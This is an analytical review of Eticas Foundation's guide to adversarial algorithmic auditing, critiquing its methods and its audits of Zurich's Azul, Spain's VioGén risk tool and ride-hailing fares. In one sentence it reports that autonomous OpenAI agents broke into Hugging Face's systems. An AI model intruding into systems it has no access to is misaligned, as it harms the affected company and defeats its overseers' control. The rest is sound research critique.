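# Eticas' Guide to Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing: How It Works and How Its Results Hold Up

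## What an adversarial audit is and how it differs from a cooperative one

Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) is a manual for adversarial audits, which examine algorithmic systems from outside, without help from the operator (the company or public body that runs the system). Auditors study systems already in use, such as a video platform's recommendations or a police force's risk scores, usually without access to the code, training data or internal records.

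Gemma Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas, an auditing organisation from Barcelona, in 2012. In 2023, according to Eticas Foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives*, it expanded to the United States and added a non-profit venture that works directly with communities. Galdon-Clavell directed the research for the guide, and Eticas researcher Iliyana Nalbantova led it. They drew on other people's audits and on Eticas' own audits of YouTube, TikTok, three ride-hailing companies and a Spanish police tool. They wrote for social scientists, journalists, data scientists, civil society groups, ordinary users and members of affected communities, meaning people who are subject to a system's decisions or reached by its outputs. A few months before the guide was published, Nalbantova said in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing* that the method of an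 audit matters more than who does it.

Eticas tells these readers that, with the right steps, they can reverse engineer a system, measure its effects and propose remedies without the developers' cooperation.

The guide defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a calculation or other problem-solving task, and a model as an algorithm after training has fitted it to a particular domain. An AI system is the whole technology around the model. Eticas' example is a mobility app together with its data pipelines and the model that predicts demand and adjusts prices. Outsiders nearly always interact with the system rather than directly with the model. A passenger who sees a fare, for example, cannot tell whether a trained model produced it or an employee typed in a surcharge. An algorithmic audit is an inspection of such a system in the setting where it operates, including its effects on people.

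### Three kinds of audit

Audits differ mainly in how closely the auditor is tied to the operator. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on EU rules for AI, classifies them by the auditor's contractual relationship with the developer. An organisation's own staff carry out first-party audits. Contractors, including the big accountancy firms and specialist auditors, carry out second-party audits. Third-party auditors have no contract with the developer. Eticas' adversarial audits are third-party, while its cooperative audits, in which independent auditors work with the development team, are second-party.

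Eticas calls a cooperative audit an "internal audit", which can cause confusion. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for audits by a dedicated team of the company's employees before a product's launch. Even Computer Weekly, reporting on Eticas, described its internal audits as ones that organisations conduct themselves. Eticas does prefer internal audits where it can get them, but it means audits by independent auditors with inside access.

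The word "independent" can mislead too. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, but the platforms hire and pay the auditors, so these are contractually second-party audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) found large inconsistencies between the resulting reports and no methods capable of assessing complex algorithmic behaviour, so a contract with the operator evidently does not guarantee a thorough audit.

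| | First-party | Cooperative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The operator's own staff | Independent auditors under contract | Outsiders with no contract |
| Access | Code, models, training data and the engineers | Whatever the development team supplies | Public outputs, public records and affected people; code only if it is public |
| Timing | Any stage, including before launch | Before, during or after development | Only after deployment |
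| Who pays | The operator | Usually the operator | The auditors, their funders or their partners |
| Who can stop publication | The operator | The operator may withhold or redact, depending on the terms | Nobody by contract, though operators can threaten to sue |
| What it can establish | Whether a product meets the firm's own standards, and where a fault arises | Bias in the data, the model or its use, often with the cause | That a disparity or harm occurs, seldom why |

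Payment is the usual reason for distrusting the first two columns. *Community-led AI Audits*, a later paper by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, argues that an outsider's position helps to remove the misaligned incentives of developers who report on themselves. That seems right, but *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns, drawing on the monitoring of companies' environmental and social records, that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits too. Eticas' work is an example of this risk. Its partners in the ride-hailing audit included the Taxi Project, which campaigns for taxi workers, who compete with the drivers on those apps. Eticas also offers cooperative audits as a service, so it stands to gain if an operator it has criticised later asks for one, though by its own account none had done so by 2023. These interests don't make its findings wrong, but they are reasons to look at the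 data as well as the auditor's independence.

Control over publication varies among cooperative audits. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2024) allows the full report to stay private if a public version is released with it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent inquiry with much tighter terms, held after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, fixed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

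An operator cannot veto an adversarial audit in this way, but it may threaten or take legal action. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024) describe two cases in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*. Meta had a legal dispute with researchers at New York University over a tool for studying political advertisements, and legal threats put pressure on AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation, to shut down its study of Instagram. Researchers may be unable to afford a court case even if they would win it.

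### What an outside audit can conclude

An adversarial audit can begin only once a system is in use, because the auditors depend on observable effects. It therefore comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed. A first-party audit, by contrast, can in principle end with a decision not to launch the system.

According to Eticas' Guide to Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing, an adversarial audit finds instances of bias or inefficiency, prompts developers to deal with them, and helps regulators and the public ask the right questions. It does not aim at a "comprehensive, conclusive assessment of the entire system", because auditors have so little internal information. Nalbantova told Computer Weekly that the audit "raises flags".

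An adversarial audit can produce solid evidence that a system treats one group worse than another, even when the auditors see only a small part of the system's activity. If they find no such evidence, they still know little about the parts they could not reach. The Eticas Foundation guide has no procedure for clearing a system. It advises auditors who detect no bias to ask how to refine their method. This is sensible when limited data might hide a harm, but it also gives auditors a reason to keep looking until they find something. Eticas did better than this advice in its TikTok audit, which reported that recommendations hardly varied with a user's attitude to migration.

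### The case for outside audits and the case for access

Eticas argues for working from outside mainly because a cooperative audit is often unavailable. Operators are not always willing to undergo an audit, and in 2023 few laws obliged them to. For example, the guide covers VioGén, a police tool that scores the danger to women in Spain who report gender violence. Eticas first asked the Spanish interior ministry for information and meetings, with a cooperative audit in mind. The ministry did not act on the request, and Eticas went ahead without it. Patricia Vázquez Pérez, then head of marketing and communications at Eticas, told Computer Weekly that the organisation usually contacts a company before an audit but mostly gets no reply, and that no company had responded to a published audit by offering to show its code.

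The legal part of this argument has weakened since, at least for large platforms, because the DSA now gives vetted researchers a route to non-public data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA doesn't help people examine police or prison risk scores.

Adversarial audits would also be useful if every operator cooperated, because some biases become visible only when a system is used with real people and can't be found by inspecting its design. The Galdon Clavell checklist therefore recommends supplementing a cooperative audit of a high-risk system with an adversarial one, both to find these biases and to check that the developers' information was complete and accurate.

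However, Raji and colleagues point out that an outsider sees only the model's outputs, while an auditor with inside access can examine intermediate models and training data, trace a fault to its origin and work with the product team to remove it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, make the same criticism of output-based studies of recommender systems, which can show how a system behaves but not why. If a risk tool misses more cases in one group than in another, the cause might be a missing variable, a badly placed threshold or officers who fill in the form differently, and each needs a different repair.

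Access can also be partial, however, and can leave out parts of the system that auditors need to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer traced about 615,000 lines of recommendation code that X, formerly Twitter, has published voluntarily. They found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Cooperative auditors can question the engineers, which helps, but the work is slow. Galdon-Clavell has told Computer Weekly that Eticas' audits take six to nine months because it takes so much work to find out how developers make decisions and where their data comes from.

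How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. More queries and a larger auditor helped more in this task than deeper access to the model. In another task, the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to a different input as its real answer, and access to the model's inner layers was decisive in detecting the substitution.

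The first result suggests that outsiders can measure a disparity fairly well without seeing inside the model. Few adversarial auditors have the conditions that made this possible, however. The simulated auditor could query the model directly and had practised on more than a thousand other models whose true gaps were known, whereas someone studying VioGén from outside cannot submit any test cases. The second result is a problem mainly for cooperative audits, where the operator supplies the evidence and could tamper with it.

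### From housing tests to any system that affects society

Adversarial audits descend from field experiments, not from accountants' inspections. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Urman and colleagues describe an experiment from that period in which pairs of testers with the same story visited 25 apartment houses. White couples were told 80 per cent of the time that a flat was available, minority couples less than half the time. Later studies sent employers equivalent CVs under different names.

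This history helps explain a dispute over the word "audit". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) agrees with earlier writers that outside evaluations without adequate access are not audits in the conventional sense. It reserves the term for examinations with formal access and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Eticas' adversarial audits do not meet that standard, though at least those with a controlled comparison meet the standard of the housing tests. The objection is fair if a reader takes "audit" to imply certification, but Eticas' own account of the method's limits rules out that meaning.

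Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, carried the housing test over to online platforms and proposed five designs:

- **Code audit.** Researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much, because harmful behaviour often arises from code and data together.
- **Noninvasive user audit.** Researchers ask users what they did and saw online, or ask them to share their search results. Faulty memory and unrepresentative samples are the main weaknesses.
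- **Scraping audit.** Researchers send a platform repeated queries and record the results. Without random assignment, causes are hard to infer.
- **Sock puppet audit.** Computer programs pose as users with chosen traits. This is the closest relative of the housing test, but it feeds the platform false data and, in 2014, risked prosecution under US computer-crime law.
- **Crowdsourced audit.** Paid or volunteer testers take the place of the programs. The authors thought this the most promising design, partly because a human user was less likely to break that law.

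They also saw that such audits would have "an inherently oppositional character". A housing study estimated discrimination across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An algorithm belongs to one company, so a study of it is in effect an investigation of that company, which can be expected to resist. Sandvig later took the legal question to court, and in March 2020 a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. In a 2021 lecture he argued for a general right to audit. He had in mind what Urman and colleagues call adversarial audits, which the algorithm's creators did not commission.

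In 2021, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* adapted Sandvig's designs for regulators of social media and added a sixth, queries through a platform's programming interface. Eticas published its *Guide to Algorithmic Auditing*, the cooperative counterpart of its 2023 guide, the same year. A passage from the 2021 guide, reproduced in Eticas Foundation's *Auditing algorithms*, presents audits as a way to make algorithms more explainable and controllable before, during or after development. The 2023 guide refers readers to the 2021 guide for code reviews and a fuller list of biases.

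In 2023, Eticas mainly changed the scope. Sandvig's diagrams show a platform and its users, with the researcher somewhere between them. Eticas replaced the platform with an AI system and the users with society, and extended the list of methods to seven. The wider scope includes people who never use the system that assesses them, such as a woman whose risk score a police officer calculates with VioGén.

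Auditors have also used the adversarial approach on a government algorithm. Eticas published its audit of VioGén in 2022, using a public record of homicide victims and interviews with 31 women. Two years later, Urman and colleagues wrote that audits of algorithms that governments use do not exist, because nobody can conduct one without the agencies' data. Whether the VioGén audit refutes this claim depends on how much such substitutes for the missing data can support.

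## Planning an audit and choosing its sources of evidence

An adversarial auditor has to find substitutes for the operator's data, and Eticas' planning method is largely about how to find them. Eticas Foundation sets out six steps, which auditors may reorder or skip to suit the case.

### From choosing a system to designing the study

The first step is to choose a system that could do serious harm and that outsiders have some chance of examining. The idea may come from earlier research, news reports or user complaints, or a civil society group may approach the auditors with a specific concern. Eticas Foundation then poses four questions about access:

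- Can the auditor use any part of the system, as anyone can with a social media platform?
- Is there open-source code or a public record about the algorithm?
- Can the auditor reach the affected community?
- Can the auditor observe the system's inputs or outputs, directly or indirectly?

One yes is enough to continue. This requirement is easy to meet, since an auditor who can only interview affected people would meet it. If every answer is no, Eticas suggests asking public authorities for information or looking for an organisation that can introduce the auditors to affected people.

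In the contextual analysis, auditors read the literature, interview experts and form hypotheses about what might go wrong. Eticas lists six biases to consider:

- **Techno-solutionist bias:** nobody considered whether a simpler tool, or none, would do.
- **Population bias:** the people who use the system differ from those its designers had in mind.
- **Omitted variable:** the model lacks an important piece of information.
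- **Historical bias:** accurate data carries existing inequality into the model.
- **Aggregation bias:** a single model suits no group, or only the dominant one.
- **Accessibility bias:** the system works for the majority but leaves out marginalised groups, particularly people with disabilities.

The list is more useful for forming hypotheses than for diagnosing a cause from outside. Eticas also encourages auditors to look for groups that earlier studies overlooked.

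Stakeholder mapping identifies who built the system, who runs it, who regulates it and whom it affects. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues give the example of software that screens CVs, where the user is a human resources officer and the people at risk are applicants from ethnic minorities. The researchers also suggest mapping who has power over whom, which helps a community decide where to direct its demands.

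In the feasibility assessment, auditors list every possible source of data, judge whether these would reveal enough about the system or its effects, and check the law and their own resources. If they find no lawful access point, Eticas Foundation advises that the audit may not be feasible for now. It sets no minimum number of participants or queries, so auditors have to judge for themselves whether a lawful source is large enough to answer their question.

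Building alliances can give auditors access to sources they could not reach alone. In the VioGén audit, for example, a representative of a foundation that works with survivors of domestic violence carried out the interviews. Eticas recommends a contract that states each side's obligations, proper credit and, where possible, payment. Partners may help define the scope and plan a campaign around the results, but Eticas wants the robustness of the audit to guide their involvement.

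Finally, the auditors set the scope, questions, methods and timetable. A question should be specific enough to test. In an audit of how YouTube portrays migrants, one question was whether the platform suggested differently framed videos to migrant and non-migrant accounts.

### Seven methods and what each can show

The choice of method depends mainly on which sources the feasibility assessment has turned up.

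| Source | Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Ethnographic audit | People who agree to interviews, surveys or observation | Harms, and how people use the system in practice | Whether the algorithm itself is biased |
| Affected people | Crowdsourcing | Users who donate records of their normal use | What real users receive | Where a bias comes from, or what happens to users unlike the volunteers |
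| Affected people | Experimental user audit | Recruits who use the system under set conditions | Differences in how it treats them | How common a problem is, since samples are small |
| Public records and code | Comparative output audit | Predictions and real outcomes, or a second system or benchmark | How often the system errs, and for whom | What the errors lead to |
| Public records and code | Open-source code audit | Published code, or code disclosed in a court case, ideally with training data | How the system is meant to work | Harms that appear only in use |
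| Live platform | Scraping | A website or app that accepts repeated queries | Patterns across places, times or search terms | What real users see, if the platform detects the script |
| Live platform | Sock puppet | A platform that lets people create accounts | How results change with a chosen trait or behaviour | The full response to a real person, whose browser holds cookies and other data |

In Eticas' use of "crowdsourcing", users behave as they normally would and give auditors the records. Sandvig and colleagues use the term for testers who carry out set tasks, much like Eticas' experimental user audit. Records of normal use are realistic, but people who use a platform differently will get different results for that reason alone, which affects what auditors can conclude. Setting tasks removes some of this variation but makes the use less natural.

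The methods also differ in how much work they take. Scraping a site or running sock puppets by hand is slow but requires no programming skills. Collecting donated data automatically requires separate software for each platform, and that software may need frequent repair.

Eticas Foundation recommends combining a method that observes the system with one that studies its effects on society. Scraping can show that a platform displays certain images more often, but not whether they hurt anyone. Interviews may show that people suffer, but the cause could be an official's decision or a rule that predates the software. If auditors can't use both methods, Eticas asks them to at least read the relevant literature and interview experts in the field.

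The YouTube audit followed this advice. Eticas scraped the most-watched videos about migrants and refugees, compared recommendations with the location set to Canada and then the UK, and created one migrant and one non-migrant account. It classified the videos' thumbnails, since analysing full-length videos would have taken too long, and found that they portrayed migrants in a dehumanising way in every setting. At an event in Madrid, it then showed preliminary results to people with a migrant background, who described the portrayal as victimising. The discussion added evidence about why such images matter, but it was not an independent check on the scraping because participants were reacting to material the auditors had already selected and analysed. The comparison between migrant and non-migrant users was also weak because it used only one account of each type.

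### Legal limits

Automated scraping and sock puppets may be illegal, depending on the country and the platform's terms of service. Eticas Foundation tells auditors to check both the local law and the terms, and to get legal advice if they have doubts about scraping. It does not treat restrictive terms alone as a reason to stop. Its auditors ran automated accounts on TikTok even though they had noted that the platform's terms were stricter than those of most large social networks.

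Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two other ways to get data, but only from the largest platforms, so neither applies to an insurer's website. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask for data that is already public on the platform if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, researchers can also apply for non-public data through a national regulator. These applicants must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. A journalist or community group would therefore need an academic partner to apply, and a firm that sells audits might not qualify.

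Personal data requests have a wider reach. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to know whether an organisation processes their data and to receive a copy. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues propose that members of a community make these requests and pass the results to the auditors. But each reply covers only one person, so auditors would need many volunteers from each group to compare two groups, and people who feel badly treated may be the most willing to take part.

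Auditors who collect personal data take on legal duties of their own. Eticas requires a signed consent form that explains any risks and how the auditors will store the data. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues add that participants should know what the data is for, how long the auditors will keep it and who else may see it. Health, ethnic origin and biometric data need particular care. The paper recommends removing names and workplaces, publishing averages or ranges instead of individual figures, and leaving out the highest and lowest values because they can identify unusual people.

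### Letting the community set the questions

In a 2025 paper presented at a side event of the AI Action Summit, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues kept the steps of the 2023 guide but changed who makes the decisions. The 2023 guide encourages partnerships, but an auditor following its usual order could choose a system and form hypotheses before looking for a partner at the fifth step. In a community-led audit, the affected community helps choose the system, write the questions and interpret the results.

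The argument for this is that auditors otherwise test only the problems they happen to think of. People who deal with a system every day know its quirks and may have a sense of which inputs lead to which results. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also criticise schemes that ask individual users to do the auditing, because many lack the technical knowledge to build a case and because some groups have long had poor access to digital services.

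The paper ranks the seven methods by how directly the community takes part. Experimental user audits come first, because community members can design the experiments as well as act as test users. Crowdsourcing, ethnography, comparative output audits and sock puppets follow. Scraping and code audits, where the community advises and observes, come last. A method that ranks low on participation can still provide better evidence for some audits. For example, comparing fares across a city requires many similar queries, which scraping can supply but a small group of volunteers can't.

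Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also recommend designing the audit around what the community plans to do next, such as a lawsuit or a campaign. This makes the results more useful but increases the pressure to find a problem. They propose that auditors share code, data and instructions, which is a partial safeguard because others can then repeat the analysis.

Readers cannot tell from the new name how much a community took part in a particular audit. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues' website now lists Eticas' earlier adversarial audits as community-led, including the TikTok audit, which took its data from nine invented accounts.

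### Azul: an audit that needed people in front of a camera

Azul is a Spanish-language virtual assistant from the insurer Zurich. It uses a webcam to estimate a customer's age, body mass index (BMI) and smoking status, then gives an indicative price for life insurance. Earlier audits had found that facial recognition performed worse for women and people of colour. Eticas suspected a similar problem for people whose disability affects their facial features, and chose to study people with Down syndrome.

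Zurich disclosed nothing about its models, and Azul could assess only a person sitting in front of a camera. Eticas Foundation therefore ruled out code, scraping, sock puppet and comparative output audits. It needed participants, so it first ran a pilot on photographs from the internet to interest an organisation that could recruit them. It took the results to several groups, and Cedown Jerez, which supports people with Down syndrome, provided the participants.

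The pilot used DeepFace, an open-source tool for analysing faces, on 60 images of people with Down syndrome and 60 of famous people without it. According to the 2023 guide, DeepFace performed significantly worse on people with Down syndrome on every measure. The figures in the audit's final report, Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023), clearly support this only for gender. DeepFace recognised 43.3 per cent of the women with Down syndrome as women, against 80 per cent of the other women, and classified every man correctly. For emotion, the reported accuracies amount to 34 correct images of people with Down syndrome and 35 of people without it. The average age error was 10.6 years for people with Down syndrome and 9.2 for the comparison group, but the Down syndrome images included children as young as four, while nobody in the comparison group was under 17.

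Eticas also overstated the gap in overall gender accuracy, which it gave as 71.7 per cent against 97.4 per cent for the comparison group. If DeepFace correctly classified all 30 men and 80 per cent of the 30 women in that group, its accuracy there was 90 per cent. The report also quotes 97.4 per cent as DeepFace's general accuracy, so Eticas may have used that figure by mistake. Famous people were also an awkward control group, because the tool's age and gender models were trained mostly on photographs of celebrities.

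*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2023), a separate study with 200 images in each group, provides better evidence for the general suspicion. It tested two commercial tools on gender recognition, age prediction and face labelling, and found lower accuracy overall for people with Down syndrome, but neither study tested Azul.

For the main audit, 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 without sat in front of Azul and followed the same instructions. Eticas planned to match the two groups carefully. Both ranged in age from 19 to 32, but the Down syndrome group had 12 men and 8 women, while the control group had 9 men and 11 women. Only 1 person in the Down syndrome group smoked, compared with 8 in the control group, which Eticas attributed to medical advice against smoking for people with Down syndrome.

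| Azul's average error | With Down syndrome | Without Down syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.19 years | 4.45 years |
| BMI | 3.82 points | 2.98 points |

The report labels the age errors as percentages but explains them as years. It also gives no margin of error, and in groups of 20 a few extreme cases can change an average considerably. The system estimated that one 23-year-old woman was five. In the BMI comparison, the participants with Down syndrome also had BMIs of up to 37.9, compared with up to 27.6 in the control group. A system that tends to give estimates near the average would make larger errors for them, whether or not it had difficulty with their faces.

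The direction of Azul's errors is also unclear. Eticas concluded that Azul tended to overestimate the ages of people with Down syndrome, which could raise their premiums. But the report's most extreme examples are women whom Azul estimated to be children. The report also lists one man's result as an overestimate of BMI, although Azul's figure was 7.5 points too low.

The audit was also supposed to look for bias in the insurance quotes. Participants were told to save an image of the price page, but the report does not compare prices. Users must also confirm Azul's estimates before they see a price, so a mistake need not affect the quote if they can correct it then. The results suggest that Azul's estimates from facial images may be less accurate for people with Down syndrome. The results do not show that Zurich quotes these people higher prices, although Galdon-Clavell and colleagues later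 cited the report under a title that mentions "price discrimination AI".

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also describe the audit as crowdsourcing, since participants donated their data. Under their own definitions, though, it was an experimental user audit, because participants followed the auditors' procedure instead of sharing records of their normal use. The final report calls it experimental testing.

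The report should have protected participants' privacy more carefully. It names the organisation that recruited the Down syndrome group and gives exact ages or BMIs for several of the group's 20 members, so people who know them might be able to identify them. Following the 2025 paper's advice to publish averages and hide extreme values would have reduced that risk.

### Ride-hailing in Roma neighbourhoods

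Sometimes a partner mainly contributes information that nobody else has. Eticas wanted to know whether ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Bolt offer different prices or worse service in Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. According to Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, the algorithms that set prices and match drivers with passengers are sensitive to past travel patterns in very small areas. Residents of areas with few past trips could therefore be at a disadvantage even if the system held no data on ethnicity.

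To test this, the auditors needed to know exactly where the settlements were. Official records were lacking, because many Roma people live in informal or temporary housing at the edges of cities and distrust government censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma rights organisation that has worked with these communities for years, supplied its own location data.

With such a map, auditors can request similar trips from a Roma settlement and from elsewhere. Choosing the comparison area is difficult because a settlement on the edge of a city may have fewer cars nearby than the centre, regardless of who lives there. The fairest comparison is with other outlying areas of similar income. Eticas' 2023 price audit found a weak to moderate tendency for fares to be higher in poorer neighbourhoods.

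Drivers may be part of the explanation too. In *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits sent 1,005 ride requests to drivers on a Hungarian carpooling platform, varying whether the passenger appeared to be Roma, disabled or neither. They found widespread discrimination against both minorities. On a ride-hailing app, an auditor who sees only that no car is available can't tell whether the algorithm failed to offer the trip or drivers turned it down. To interpret a percentage of unavailable rides, the auditor would also need the number of requests and the rate in comparable areas.

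Galdon-Clavell and colleagues described the Roma audit as unpublished work in progress in January 2025, and it was not on their website's list of published audits at the start of December 2026. Publishing the map will require some care because a settlement's location reveals its residents' ethnic origin. The 2025 paper suggests releasing only aggregated or synthetic data in such cases and letting other researchers apply for the original.

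## Measuring bias and impact from partial data

Once auditors have their evidence, they must decide whether it shows bias and whom that bias harms. Eticas Foundation has them start from the six types of bias they considered during planning. For example, if they suspect that a risk tool omits a variable, they ask which cases it misses. Eticas then suggests analysing numerical data with techniques such as significance tests, accuracy metrics and a confusion matrix (a table of correct and incorrect predictions), and sorting interviews and videos by theme or content.

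Eticas does not specify a fairness metric or how large a gap must be to count as bias. The guide's glossary has no entry for "bias" or "impact". It defines an impact assessment only as a check on how data processing affects people's rights over their personal data. This definition would leave out the harm to a woman whom the police fail to protect.

Some freedom in choosing metrics is unavoidable, since no single metric suits both a risk score and a video feed. But it makes the audits hard to compare. Eticas measured Azul by average error, VioGén by recall (the share of real cases that a system flags), ride-hailing fares by correlation and TikTok by the kinds of video it recommended, so the results don't show which system treats people least fairly. Without a threshold for what counts as bias, two auditors could also see the same five-point gap and reach opposite conclusions. Even for a single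 system, the result can depend on the metric, because a tool may catch the same share of real cases in two groups but raise more false alarms in one. An auditor who picks the metric after seeing the data can often find one that shows a gap.

### VioGén: measuring a risk tool from a record of deaths

When a woman in most of Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. VioGén adds up their weights and assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciable" to "extreme". The officer can raise the level but not lower it.

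Because the interior ministry did not share the data it had used to build and test the tool, Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) used a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. Between 2009 and 2019, there were 475 such killings in the regions that use VioGén, and 126 of the victims had previously gone to the police. Eticas counted the 55 who had received a protection order as cases the system had detected and the 71 who had not as false negatives, which gives a recall of 55/126, or 43.7 per cent.

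This figure measures the recall of the whole system, not of the algorithm alone. Judges issue protection orders, and the record contains no VioGén scores, so a woman whom VioGén rated as high risk would count as a false negative if a judge refused her an order. Eticas acknowledged that its data reflected the whole system, including the judge's decision.

A record of victims also leaves out everyone who survived. The two hypothetical systems below have each assessed 10,000 women, 20 of whom were later killed.

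| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Killed despite protection | 8 | 8 |
| Killed without protection (false negatives) | 12 | 12 |
| Protected and not killed (includes false positives) | 992 | 5,992 |
| Neither protected nor killed | 8,988 | 3,988 |

An outsider with a list of victims sees only the top two rows. Both systems have a recall of 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, so the outsider can't tell them apart. But System B protects six times as many women and would need far more police officers.

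The missing rows also hide the system's successes. Suppose that 12 of the survivors in System A would have died without protection. The system would then have identified 20 of the 32 women in mortal danger, a recall of 62.5 per cent. Recall calculated from the list of victims would still be 40 per cent, because the list leaves out those 12 survivors. Eticas' figure has the same weakness. It could be low because the authorities overlook women in danger, or partly because protection works for the women they identify.

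VioGén's developers also have data on survivors, so they can fill in every row. Eticas quotes their results for a newer part of the tool, a scale that predicts homicide. It had a recall of 84 per cent and correctly classed 60 per cent of the women who were not killed as lower risk. These results do not refute the 43.7 per cent, because the police began using the scale only in March 2019, near the end of the period Eticas studied, and the developers measured scores, not protection orders. But Eticas is right to be wary of relying on the developers' results, since most published research on VioGén came from people who had helped to build it.

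A University of Valencia team later had somewhat better access. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes the team's study, which combined public data with information from the authorities and interviews with police officers and judges.

### Childless women, police protection and officers' decisions

Eticas compared recall across five characteristics and found the largest gap between women with and without children. Of the 100 mothers, 48 had received a protection order, compared with 6 of the 21 childless women, a gap of 19 percentage points. Eticas divided this gap by the overall recall, reported the result as 44 per cent, and called it significant.

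A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that if having children made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Three more orders among the childless women would have raised their recall to 43 per cent, almost the overall figure. Eticas' counts also imply that women whose children were all adults received orders most often, in 18 out of 32 cases, against 30 out of 68 for women with children under 18. The gap therefore seems unlikely to have arisen simply because the authorities responded to danger to young children.

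Eticas concluded that childless women had systematically received lower risk scores, but it had no scores to base this on. Childless women may have asked for orders less often, or judges may have refused their requests more often. The gap in orders isn't evidence of bias in the algorithm, though it is a good reason to ask the ministry for the scores.

Eticas also reported that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it. It based this on official statistics for open cases, counting those at medium risk or above as protected. Those cases made up 12.9 per cent of the total, which is closer to one in eight. The figure measures how the police allocate protection, but not whether they make mistakes. An auditor would need to know how many of the other women were attacked again to measure that.

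According to Eticas, VioGén assigns only as many "extreme" scores as police resources allow. The developers considered those resources when they set the thresholds for an earlier version. But the share of open cases at medium risk or above rose from 5.8 per cent in 2015 to 12.9 per cent in 2021, so the system evidently had no fixed quota for protection.

The finding that officers raise the score in only 5 per cent of cases comes from a 2014 study, which predates the version of VioGén that Eticas audited. Eticas took the finding as a sign that the system is automated in practice. That may be right, but the figure would be the same if officers had thought carefully and agreed with the score. A better test would be to check, in cases that later turned violent, whether the officers had recorded warning signs that the score missed.

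The fieldwork gives a better idea of what can go wrong before VioGén calculates anything. Eticas' partner, the Ana Bella Foundation, found 31 women through its network of survivors. One had an anxiety attack while answering the questions and went to hospital. Another said police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Officers in a second city accepted it, and VioGén rated her as high risk.

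More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the form. Eticas warned that the sample was too small to represent all users, but also wrote that such problems led to poor or biased inputs in 80 per cent of cases. Nobody had compared the women's answers on the form with what had happened to them, and a woman who found a question confusing may still have answered it correctly.

The Ana Bella Foundation credits the audit with contributing to a new version, VioGén 2, and with helping to save lives. Its statement, on the website of Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, gives no figures. The claim about saving lives would need evidence that repeat attacks fell because of changes the audit prompted.

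### Ride-hailing: from correlated prices to collusion

The Taxi Project itself carried out the price-fixing analysis for Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023). Vink (2023), in *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms*, describes the analysis as research to prepare a complaint against the companies. The researchers requested fares from Uber, Cabify and Bolt every ten minutes for three months, on eight routes in Madrid and seven in Andalusia. They calculated how closely each pair of companies' fares moved together, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

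| Range of correlations | Madrid, 8 routes | Andalusia, 7 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Bolt | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Uber and Cabify | 0.11 to 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Cabify and Bolt | 0.04 to 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Eticas classed correlations of 0.5 or more as strong. Only 5 of the 45 correlations reached that level, all between Uber and Bolt in Madrid. These are the "5/8" of trips that show price-fixing according to Eticas' web summary of the audit, *(Un)Fairness in Mobility*.

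One would expect prices to be correlated even if the companies respond separately to the same demand. All three raise fares when many people want a car, so their prices should rise together when it rains or a full train arrives at Atocha, Madrid's main station, even if none of them looks at the others' prices. Three of the five routes with strong correlations start at Atocha. Shared costs, such as fuel, can also make prices move together.

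Eticas argued that the correlations between Uber's fares and those of Cabify and Bolt were probably not spurious, because Cabify's and Bolt's fares were more weakly correlated with each other. It inferred that both companies were coordinating with Uber. But Bolt's fares tracked Uber's closely only in Madrid, and Cabify's tracked them more closely in Andalusia, where Bolt's hardly tracked them at all. Cabify's fares also varied much less than the others', which may mean that they respond less to demand.

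The companies' average fares differed considerably too. A trip from Málaga airport to Puerto Banús cost €84 with Uber, €65 with Cabify and €56 with Bolt. These differences rule out a single fixed price but not collusion, since the companies could agree to keep their prices a certain amount apart.

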